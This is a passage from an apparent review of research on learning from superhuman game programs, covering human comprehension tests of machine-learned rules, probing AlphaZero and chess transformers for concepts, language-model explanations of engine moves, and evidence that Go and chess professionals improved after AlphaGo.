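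Shapiro also ran the algorithm without any such structure and obtained 50 trees, all of them also 100 per cent correct. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether people can read a rule. The structured rules were readable because Kopec and Shapiro had divided the problem along lines that chess players already use. The program filled in the details of this human explanation and ensured that it had no exceptions. It did not find a new way to think about the ending, and its rules show only whether White can win, not which move to make.

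In an ending like two bishops against knight, even the expert has run out of concepts, so a program would have to invent them. Michie and Hayes-Michie reported that Stephen Muggleton had written two programs that did this, DUCE and CIGOL, and called them the first fully successful algorithms of their kind. They were assessing their own team's work in a final report to its sponsor. The benefit to people would come from teaching the machine's concepts to human experts, which they listed as a separate aim.

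Matej Guid, Martin Možina and colleagues tried another way of combining expert and machine in *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2009). They studied the ending of bishop and knight against a lone king. With best play the win takes at most 33 moves, but it is notoriously difficult, and Anna Ushenina failed to complete it in 2013 when she was women's world champion. In their method, a program learns rules for choosing the next goal, such as pushing the king towards a particular corner. When the rules fail in a position, an expert explains why a different move is better, and the program must use that reason in its next set of rules. The result is an ordered list of goals that a player can pursue with a little calculation at each step, which puts it in the human window.

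Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, object that this general approach still doesn't meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion. Although an expert's reasons go into the rules, other people may not understand the result. To find out, someone has to give people the rules and test their understanding.

### Testing what people learn from a machine

Muggleton and colleagues modelled their test on the reading exercises that schools give children. A person studies a short program written as logical rules, then answers questions about what follows from it. The person's score measures how well they understood the program.

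In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students read definitions of four family relations, with each relation's name replaced by the letter *p*. Those who worked out that one of the definitions described "ancestor" answered an average of 5.75 out of 7 questions correctly. Those who gave it a wrong name averaged 3.08. The gap may partly reflect ability, since a student who is good at logic will do better at both tasks, but the same pattern appeared in all four relations.

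The experiment also tested whether a shorter program is easier to understand. The definition of a great-grandparent takes eight rules if it mentions only fathers and mothers, and three if it first defines a parent. Shortening the program produced at most a weak improvement, and only in one version of the task (*p* = 0.09; researchers usually require less than 0.05). Students gained more from connecting a definition to an idea they already had than from reading fewer lines.

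In the second experiment, the team disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an invented branch of chemistry. Participants who saw only examples failed to discover the relation. When they received the rule that a learning program called Metagol had induced from examples, they applied it correctly to new cases. This was the first experimental demonstration of the ultra-strong criterion. However, the rule was very simple, and people use it every day when they talk about grandparents. The result shows that a relation can be hard to find but easy to apply, which is encouraging for machine teaching, but the experiment did not test relations as complex as those in a long chess win.

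Ai and colleagues moved the test to a game, where an explanation must account for the opponent's replies. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Two players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The structure is the same as in noughts and crosses, but people don't recognise it and so can't rely on childhood experience. In three earlier trials with the ordinary game, the team had found no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well.

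A program called MIPlain learned three rules for winning. A "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is still empty.

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and choose it so that after the block you can win in two.

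The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, split at random into two groups of 29. All answered 15 questions, trained on nine examples, and then answered 15 more questions. During training, one group learned only which of two moves was correct. The other also saw the machine's rule applied to each position in words and pictures.

| Task | Effect of the machine's explanation |
|---|---|
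| Win in one move | No significant difference |
| Win in two moves | Better than learning from examples alone (*p* = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Worse than learning from examples alone (*p* = 0.005) |

The rule for three moves is correct, but people who studied it played worse than people who had to work things out for themselves. Ai and colleagues attribute this to how much a person has to hold in mind. The full rule has seven parts, while participants' descriptions of their strategy rarely covered more than one or two. Someone who remembers only a fragment, such as "make one pair", may follow it and make a bad move that ordinary caution would have avoided. For the one-move win, the rule did no harm but saved no effort, because applying it takes as much work as looking for the winning line.

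The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. The team made the comparison for three kinds of question, which raises the chance of a fluke. A strict correction multiplies each *p* value by three, after which the harm is still significant (0.015) but the benefit no longer is (0.084). The team kept only people whose scores before training were close to the average, so the results may not hold for beginners or strong players. A second sample, of students, was too small to be conclusive, with only nine people left in its main comparison.

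If people fail because a rule is too big to take in at once, teaching it in parts should help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this with sorting in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. Participants arranged fruits by weight using only a balance that compares two at a time. Merge sort, an efficient method, repeatedly combines two short sorted rows into a longer one, so merging is a natural first lesson. The team recruited 124 people and analysed the results of 79, again those near the average on a reasoning test. They divided participants into four groups by whether merging or sorting came first and whether the merging training included machine explanations.

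People who learned merging first sorted significantly better in the final test (*p* = 0.001). The explanations made no significant difference to merging or sorting scores. Timing may partly explain the effect of order, because the groups that started with merging practised sorting closer to the final test.

Records of which fruits people compared show how their sorting methods changed. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, merge sort rose from 2.5 per cent of attempts in training to 10 per cent in the final test. Among those given explanations, it rose only from zero to 2.5 per cent, and there was a larger increase in quicksort, a different efficient method that the machine had not explained.

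## Reading the concepts inside chess and Go programs

In those experiments, the machine's rule already existed in words or symbols, and people only had to learn it. AlphaZero has no such rule. It plays full chess and Go, which are far too large for a tablebase, and what it has learned is stored in its network's weights, so researchers have to find its ideas there before they can teach them to people.

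### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network has 20 blocks of calculation between its input and these outputs, and each block adds a correction to the activations it receives.

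The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, then simulates many lines of play. Each simulation follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program updates the average value of every move along the line. At each step, the simulation takes the move with the highest

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the average value found after that move so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of earlier simulations through the position, *n* is the number that chose this move, and *c* sets how widely the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1, the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, and A keeps averaging a value of 0.1. If B counts as 0 until the program tries it, the first five simulations go to A and the sixth to B. If B then turns out to be worth 0.5, it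 gets most of the later simulations. In a match, the program plays the move that it simulated most often.

People wrote the rules of chess, this formula and the training procedure, but the program learns the probabilities and values by playing itself. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the policy closer to the search's choices and the value closer to the actual results. A printout of the search, like the one Kasparov wanted from Deep Blue, would trace the program's choices to numbers from the network, not to factors people had chosen.

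### Looking for human concepts

McGrath and colleagues tested whether the network's activations contain anything a chess player would recognise. They used probes, which are simple models each trained to read one concept from the activations. They defined a concept as any calculation that turns a position into a number. The bishop-pair concept, for example, is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written formulas for features such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 of their own.

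For each concept, they computed the correct numbers for up to 100,000 positions from human games and recorded AlphaZero's activations in the same positions. They then looked for weights *w* that made

*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

as close as possible to the correct number, where *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the activations at one layer and *b* is a constant. A penalty on large weights kept the probe simple. The weights form a concept vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to the concept. The team left AlphaZero's own weights alone and tested each probe on new positions. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training.

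Since the position always contains the answer, a probe might succeed even if the network had learned nothing. The team therefore tested probes on the raw input and on an untrained network, and these did badly for many concepts. On the trained network, probes detected many of the concepts accurately, though seldom perfectly. Accuracy usually stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose steeply. Within the trained network, accuracy rose through the early blocks and levelled off by about the tenth block.

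The team also tried to predict the value AlphaZero gave a position from six of Stockfish's concepts. Material and space began to help after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to help only after 8,000 and mattered much more from 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those in beginners' chess books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the team, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw any of these results. He thought that the version from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely, and that the version from step 32,000 exploited this to win all 100 of their games. He saw the main differences between later versions in king safety.

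AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it didn't learn these concepts by copying people. But a probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe can read. For example, probes could read Stockfish's "imbalance" concept, a score for particular combinations of pieces, from the early layers but not from the last block, and the concept contributed almost nothing to the prediction of AlphaZero's value. To show that a concept affects the choice of move, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

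Activations in Go networks can predict which terms appear in human commentary on a position. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a study of language models that play Go, also warns that a network may contain a readable signal for atari (a threat to capture stones) and still not apply the concept properly when it chooses a move.

A probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 of these positions where the probe was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore this because its search plays such exchanges out. AlphaZero's network apparently has to look a little way ahead itself, so the two programs divide the work between evaluation and search differently.

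Some of what a network learns may be an accident of training. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared how the four networks replied to the Ruy Lopez opening. Many strong players consider two of Black's replies equally good. Each network gave one of these replies a probability of at least 85 per cent, but two networks chose one reply and two chose the other. Someone who studied only one network might have mistaken its preference for a discovery about chess.

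The team also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without human labels. Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

### Teaching grandmasters something new

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four of the best players in the world.

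The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's games contained anything that human games lacked. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. At the end of the network's main part, AlphaZero's games gave 8,269 directions and human games gave 7,857. The layer that produces the policy showed a similar gap. The extra directions might contain new ideas, but they might also reflect odd positions from which people can learn nothing, so the team needed further tests.

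They searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with a line that it rejected. If some concept motivated the chosen plan, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line. They therefore looked for the vector *v* that

minimises |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

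where *z*ₜ⁺ are the activations *t* moves into the chosen line, *z*ₜ⁻ are those in the rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Taken literally, a vector of zeros would satisfy this, so in practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin.

Suppose a network has only two activations, which are 5 and 3 in the chosen line and 1 and 2 in the rejected one, and the margin is 1. The vector (0.25, 0) meets the margin because 0.25 × (5 − 1) = 1. Using only the second activation would require the vector (0, 1), whose total is four times as large. Minimising the total therefore tends to produce vectors that use few activations. The problem is also convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and a computer can find it reliably even for a layer with 16,384 activations.

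Many meaningless vectors could fit a single pair of lines, so the team added rejected lines that branched off later in the chosen plan. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the resulting vectors were useless, and the team used two filters to discard them. The first tested whether a vector could be taught. For each vector, the team collected other positions in which it separated the chosen line from the rejected one. As a student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. These students improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

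The second filter tested for novelty. The team tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, then from those in human games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match however many they used, which removed another 27.1 per cent. About 17 of every 1,000 vectors would pass both filters. Passing the novelty filter shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a strong player might still have thought of it.

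The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first looked for the best moves unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

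| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues report the last gain as 6 points, which doesn't match their fractions. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

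The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts give a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation, so the gain is less certain than reported.

The study also had no control group. A grandmaster who saw a dozen of AlphaZero's answers might just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think grandmasters look for such moves anyway. They had ruled out a similar problem for the student networks by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But no grandmaster studied random positions, so the experiment lacks the comparison that Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires.

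One of the puzzles shows what the players had to learn. A grandmaster moved his bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first and returns it to e3 only after Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. That pawn move weakens the shelter of Black's king. Three moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six on the usual scale, and have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

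A strong player can follow this explanation. It's much harder to say what the puzzle has in common with another from the same concept, in which White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of his own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, but warn that this description may be incomplete. They also compared the vector with concepts that already have names and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Those descriptions would fit many chess plans. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from none out of four to two out of four, so he may have learned something that neither he nor the researchers could name. The vector may also combine several ideas that have no single name.

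### Where human concepts fade

AlphaZero's later layers were the hardest to explain. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) measured how well probes work at different depths of another chess network. This network is a transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use, with 270 million weights. It takes in a position and a candidate move as a string of characters, processes them in a single pass through 18 layers, and plays at grandmaster level without any search.

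Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six concepts. One was the knight outpost, a knight on an advanced square where enemy pawns cannot easily drive it away. The probes had to distinguish positions with a concept from positions without it, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. In layers 2 to 5, the best method was right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent for most concepts.

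They then turned to Chess960, which is chess with the back-row pieces shuffled before the game so that players cannot rely on memorised openings. The network plays it at close to amateur strength. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the results of the most accurate method for probes trained on standard chess.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
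| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues put the drop at 10 to 20 per cent across all their methods and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their full results show smaller losses, from 1.5 to just under 12 percentage points, and only four of the 18 losses exceed 10 points. Part of the loss may also come from the probes, which were trained only on standard positions. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, but they had very few training examples.

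They also conclude that the network thinks less like a human as it becomes more capable. However, their evidence compares layers within one network, and layer 15 is a later stage of the calculation, not a stronger player. Near the output, the network has to turn what it has computed into a score for one move, and it may no longer need a separate record of who controls the centre. McGrath and colleagues suggested something similar about AlphaZero's later blocks, but added that these might instead be computing things outside the study's list of concepts. Finding out whether stronger networks share fewer concepts with people requires comparing networks of different strength.

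Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, came closer to such a comparison by changing the strength of play while keeping the network's weights fixed. Maia-3 is an eight-layer transformer that imitates human players, and one of its inputs is the rating of the player to imitate. Litman raised this rating from 700, a beginner's level, to 2500. The network has 128 attention heads, small parts that combine information from different squares. At each rating, he removed the contribution of one head at a time and measured how much this changed the network's score for a move. Unlike probing, removing a head tests whether it affects the output.

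As the rating rose, the average depth of the parts that mattered increased for every kind of move he measured. The largest increase, 0.88 of a layer, was for knight forks in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. So findings about which parts matter at one level of play may not hold at another, even in the same network. Maia-3's deeper layers may still be readable, though. *Chessformer* (2026) used an additional network to split Maia-3's activations into simpler features, and many of these responded to familiar tactics such as forks and pins, most strongly on the squares involved.

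### Explaining a move without opening the engine

Most players who consult an engine want a reason in words, not a vector. Language models can explain engine moves in words, but in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) found that these explanations were often shallow. The researchers asked models to explain why Stockfish preferred one move to another by naming motifs, which are features of a position such as a trapped piece or an exposed king. The models had to write each motif as a short program that returns true or false for any position.

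A good motif should hold in the positions that follow the better move and fail in those that follow the worse one. Press and Golubev took 100 positions from master games and had Stockfish play on after both moves. They showed each model four positions from each side and tested its motifs on 24 new ones:

- eight in which the better move had kept its advantage, where the motif should be true
- eight that followed the worse move, where it should be false
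- eight "nearby negatives", which began with the better move but lost the advantage through a later mistake, where it should also be false

The generalisation score is the lowest of the three accuracies, so a motif that is right in seven, six and two of the eight positions scores 25 per cent. The nearby negatives catch motifs such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which may separate the two moves perfectly but have nothing to do with the advantage. When asked directly, Anthropic's language model Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent. One of its motifs checked only that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5.

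Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has a model collect reusable motifs before it explains anything. The model proposes a motif, and a program counts how often it holds in 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, the motif "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. The program keeps a motif if the gap exceeds one point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with a better one already in the collection. The collection is complete after 100 rounds. To explain a move, the program picks the motifs that have a large gap and fit the positions following that move, and the model puts them into words.

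BinProp raised the average score of all eight models tested, and Fable 5's was the highest at 29.6 per cent. It also raised every model's score in Go, where Fable 5 went from 15.9 to 31.4 per cent with motifs about territory and groups of stones in danger of capture.

These figures are still low. A rule that answered at random in each position would average about 35 per cent, because the score is the lowest of three accuracies, which would usually be only moderately below one half. A motif tied to particular squares tends to score much lower, because neighbouring positions share most of their pieces and the motif often holds in nearly all of them. The rise from 3.1 to 29.6 per cent therefore shows that Fable 5 relied less on particular squares, but not that its explanations had become reliable.

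Two further tests give the score some support. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and the evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66). They also asked 15 titled players to choose between BinProp's explanations and the direct ones without knowing which was which. The players preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices (95 per cent confidence interval, 48.5 to 70.9 per cent). The interval includes 50 per cent, so the players may have had no preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 per cent of the time. The study didn't test whether anyone played better after reading the explanations.

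A readable explanation can also be hard to use. In Fable 5's collection, 19 of the 20 motifs combined several ideas, so the same motif could apply to different positions for different reasons. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, scored almost as well, at 29.1 per cent, and 20 of its 30 motifs used only one idea.

Press and Golubev point out that their score measures how well a motif distinguishes good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp uses Stockfish's moves and evaluations but does not examine how Stockfish's network computed them. A faithful explanation would name the factors that produced the engine's choice. If BinProp's explanation for a move is that it traps a bishop, that may be a sound reason for a person to play it, even if the trapped bishop played no part in Stockfish's calculation.

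## What players have learned from superhuman programs

Professional players can learn from a program without researchers first extracting concepts from its network. They can watch it play, try out its moves and work out the reasons for themselves. Go professionals began doing this in earnest in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

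### Move 37

The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it towards the edge of the board. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that players learn from a very young age to make a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and Go players were so surprised that they thought the operator might have put the stone in the wrong place.

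AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, so it could estimate how likely a person was to choose any given move. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) gives its estimate for move 37 as 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search still rated the move above those a person was more likely to play.

A club player can follow today's usual explanation of the move. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent take solid territory along the fourth, and teachers thought this gave away too much. But in this position, the new stone worked with AlphaGo's other stones to give it influence over the centre that was worth more than the territory. Silver says that the move is now part of Go knowledge. In terms of the three levels of comprehension, people can follow the reasons for the move, but carrying out the method is harder because the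 explanation gives no rule for weighing influence against territory in the next game.

Move 37 is also famous because AlphaGo won the game. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the whole game using KataGo, a free program far stronger than any person. AlphaGo's chances of winning rose most sharply at move 50, so move 37 did not decide the game by itself.

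Silver also describes a change in joseki, the standard sequences of corner moves that people had refined over many centuries. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned from the rules alone, rediscovered the human joseki during 40 days of training and then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study the new sequences and play them in top-level games.

### Better moves in professional Go

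In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether professional Go players as a group had improved. They examined 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose the best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The professional's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if the two chances were 55 and 52 per cent, it scored 97. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

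The team also identified the first new move in each game, the one that made it differ from every earlier game in the records. After 2016 these moves came earlier in the game, and their quality rose more than that of other moves. The table shows average quality relative to an ordinary move before AlphaGo, adjusted for player and move number.

| Kind of move | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
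| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Players used to lose about 0.6 percentage points when they left known paths, and now they lose about 0.1. Shin and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo encouraged players to explore and that this improved their play. But only one of the 60 moves measured in each game is the first new one, so its extra gain adds less than 0.01 points to the average. Nearly all of the measured improvement comes from the other moves. Exploration may have improved those too, but the comparison doesn't test that, and Shin and colleagues leave the causal question open.

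*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019 with the choices of Leela Zero, another superhuman program. Before February 2017, when the first such program became available to the public, a professional's move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's best move. Afterwards the average loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of roughly 30 per cent. A player's total loss over their 15 moves fell from about 37 points to 26, though opponents' mistakes offset much of such losses. Players also made fewer serious errors, and their worst error in a game was smaller.

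Both teams judged people's play using the kind of program they train with. A player who picks up a program's habits will score better even where those habits are wrong, and superhuman Go programs do have weaknesses, which people have exploited to beat them with unusual play. Still, the programs are so much stronger than people that playing more like them should nearly always mean playing better. Professionals aren't allowed to consult a program during a game, so the improvement is in their own unaided play.

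### Why chess looks different

Chess players have practised against computers for much longer. Choi and colleagues describe a study by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, *Training with AI* (2023), which used a difference in access during the Cold War. Players in Western Europe could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players could not until 1989. Access helped mainly weaker players and those with few human opponents to train against. The computers of that time were worse than the best players, so they served more as practice opponents than as teachers.

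*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) found that the top chess players improved gradually from 1985 to 2021, with no jump when neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s. The study covered the top 20 players of each year, with separate groups for juniors and seniors. It compared over 11.6 million moves, including those of the opponents, with the choices of the engine Stockfish. The top juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when strong chess programs and the internet had become widely available.

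Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his hero in 2019 and said it had made him a very different player. He began to sacrifice material for long-term piece activity much more often, and went 125 games without a loss. Yet his moves in those years matched Stockfish's no more closely than in his best earlier seasons. He may have learned a new way to pose problems for opponents, which would not show up in a measure of accuracy.

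Bilalić and colleagues think that Go players had more to learn from the new programs than chess players did. The strongest chess engines had already overtaken people by the mid-2000s, and the neural engines added fewer than 30 points on the Elo scale, which rates playing strength from game results. Go programs before AlphaGo scored below 2,000 on a scale where the best people reach about 3,800, so they weren't useful to learn from. The new ones soon passed 4,000.

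The studies also cover different parts of the game. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves because top players know them from opening theory. The Go studies mainly measured the opening, where players can most easily prepare with a program.

### Tension, and what a time series cannot prove

Cerioli and colleagues asked whether Go players have changed their style as well as their accuracy. They were interested in tension, by which they mean how much the different parts of the board depend on one another. For example, if Black has two weak groups and White has an unsettled group between them, a single stone may affect all three, and neither player can deal with one fight at a time.

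To measure tension on a Go board, the researchers treated each connected chain of stones and each disputed area as a point in a network. Their program placed an extra stone on a random empty spot, and KataGo estimated again who would end up controlling each part of the board. If the estimates for two chains, or for a chain and a disputed area, tended to shift together, the program drew a strong link between them. The link was weaker the farther apart they were. Tension is the network's largest eigenvalue, a single number that is high when many strong links connect to one another.

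The average tension in professional Go games, added up over the first 200 moves, was roughly level from 1980 until 2007, started to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. These figures are based on about 150 games for each four-year period from 1980 to 2026. Professional games now come close to the tension in games that Leela Zero plays against itself.

The rise in tension began eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee, so AlphaGo cannot have started it. Cerioli and colleagues point to earlier programs such as Crazy Stone, but professionals were far stronger than those programs and had little reason to imitate them. The rise may have had another cause, such as a change in fashion or in which countries' players reached the big tournaments. More tension also doesn't mean better play. Among amateurs, tension falls as skill increases, because beginners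 get into tangled local fights that stronger players avoid. Cerioli and colleagues reasonably conclude that professionals didn't raise the tension just by getting better, but this doesn't explain where the new style came from.

A time series can show when play changed but not why, because any two things that grow over the same decades will appear related. In chess, the accuracy of the top 20 players correlates at 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine, but it would also correlate with the spread of the internet or of professional coaching. The timing in Go is more persuasive because the change was abrupt. Choi and colleagues also found that players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Younger players probably used the programs more, but the team had no records of who used them, and younger players may also learn faster from any source.

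Bilalić and colleagues describe a study by Shin and others that offers the most useful comparison. Professional Go players who could not use the new programs during military service in South Korea did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Military service also takes time away from training, but the result makes it much harder to explain their peers' improvement without the programs.

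### Copying and understanding

Players could have achieved all this by memorising moves. A program on a home computer shows several good moves in any position, the chance of winning after each, and the best replies to whatever the player tries, but it doesn't explain why a move is good. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, has said that he studies the program's suggestions and uses it to predict opponents' opening moves. Choi and colleagues found that professionals chose the program's first choice more often after 2017, and that young players shifted more towards its first choice than towards its top three or top five. This is good evidence that they learned from the program, but players who had only memorised its first choices would produce the same pattern.

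Shin and colleagues ran several tests to separate memory from judgement:

- They removed the 40 per cent or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have left every earlier game in the records, so a player can rarely have seen the exact position before. Moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- They looked at replies made just after an opponent had left the program's preferred line. These improved as well.

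The second test is the strongest because nobody can memorize a reply to every position that might arise by then. A player could pass the first by remembering a program's second choice, and the third by preparing for common mistakes. Even at move 40, a corner of the board may match a player's preparation, so remembered patterns can help when the whole position is unfamiliar. Still, the tests together make it unlikely that professionals only recite moves. They seem to have changed how they judge positions, at least in roughly the first third of the game.

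Players have much less to guide them later in the game. Choi and colleagues found that players improved most in the early stages. Cerioli and colleagues counted the moves by which modern professionals gave away more than three points of territory while the result was still in doubt. Professionals made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves, but the rate rose to 5 to 10 per cent between moves 80 and 150, and to close to 15 per cent around moves 170 to 190. On average, professionals made these errors in 4.4 per cent of moves, compared with 2.1 per cent for a mixed group of tournament programs.

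Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people have learned to enter complex positions but still find them harder to handle than programs do. Players do make more errors as fights accumulate, but tension peaks at around move 90 and then falls while the error rate keeps rising, so this kind of complexity cannot be the whole reason. The researchers acknowledge that tiredness and lack of time may account for much of the late rise. They counted errors only in games since 2016, so their figures don't show whether late play has got better or worse.

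If players were copying, their games should also become more alike. Brinkmann and colleagues note that human moves have matched those of programs much more often since 2017, and Cerioli and colleagues cite evidence that players are converging on fewer patterns. This convergence can occur alongside the increase in novelty. If everyone abandoned ten old openings for two new ones and then branched off sooner within them, games would start more alike but still reach moves outside the historical record earlier. Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, as if people had already seen them, and the increase in novelty hardly changed. So players weren't getting their new moves simply by repeating the programs' games.

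Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, agrees that programs have improved many standard sequences. But he found that the change in the mix of openings, which stood out in 2018, was brief and modest by historical standards. Players abandoned far more of their old moves in the mid-20th century, without any influence from programs.

Go professionals are like the comparison group in Michie's ultra-strong criterion, who study examples alone, but they have still improved. They gained what understanding they have largely on their own, by comparing the program's choices with what they already knew, as the grandmasters in the AlphaZero experiment also had to do.

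### Human and machine together

People might also understand things that the programs miss. If so, a person with an engine should play better than the engine alone.

In June 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León in which each could consult a computer. They drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. In his 2010 *New York Review of Books* essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

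The essay also describes a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters with strong computers took part, but the winners were two American amateurs who used three ordinary computers at once. They contributed more understanding of the engines than of chess, and were skilled at deciding which positions to examine more deeply and at comparing the engines' answers. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method for using engines could beat both a strong engine alone and a strong player who used an engine badly.

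Teams of people and engines did not keep their advantage over engines alone. In a 2014 tournament of the same kind, the teams won 53 games and engines alone won 42, according to Kevin Kelly's book *The Inevitable* (2016). Those totals depend on how many of each entered, so they are only weak evidence that the teams were still ahead. In 2017 an engine playing alone finished first in a similar event.

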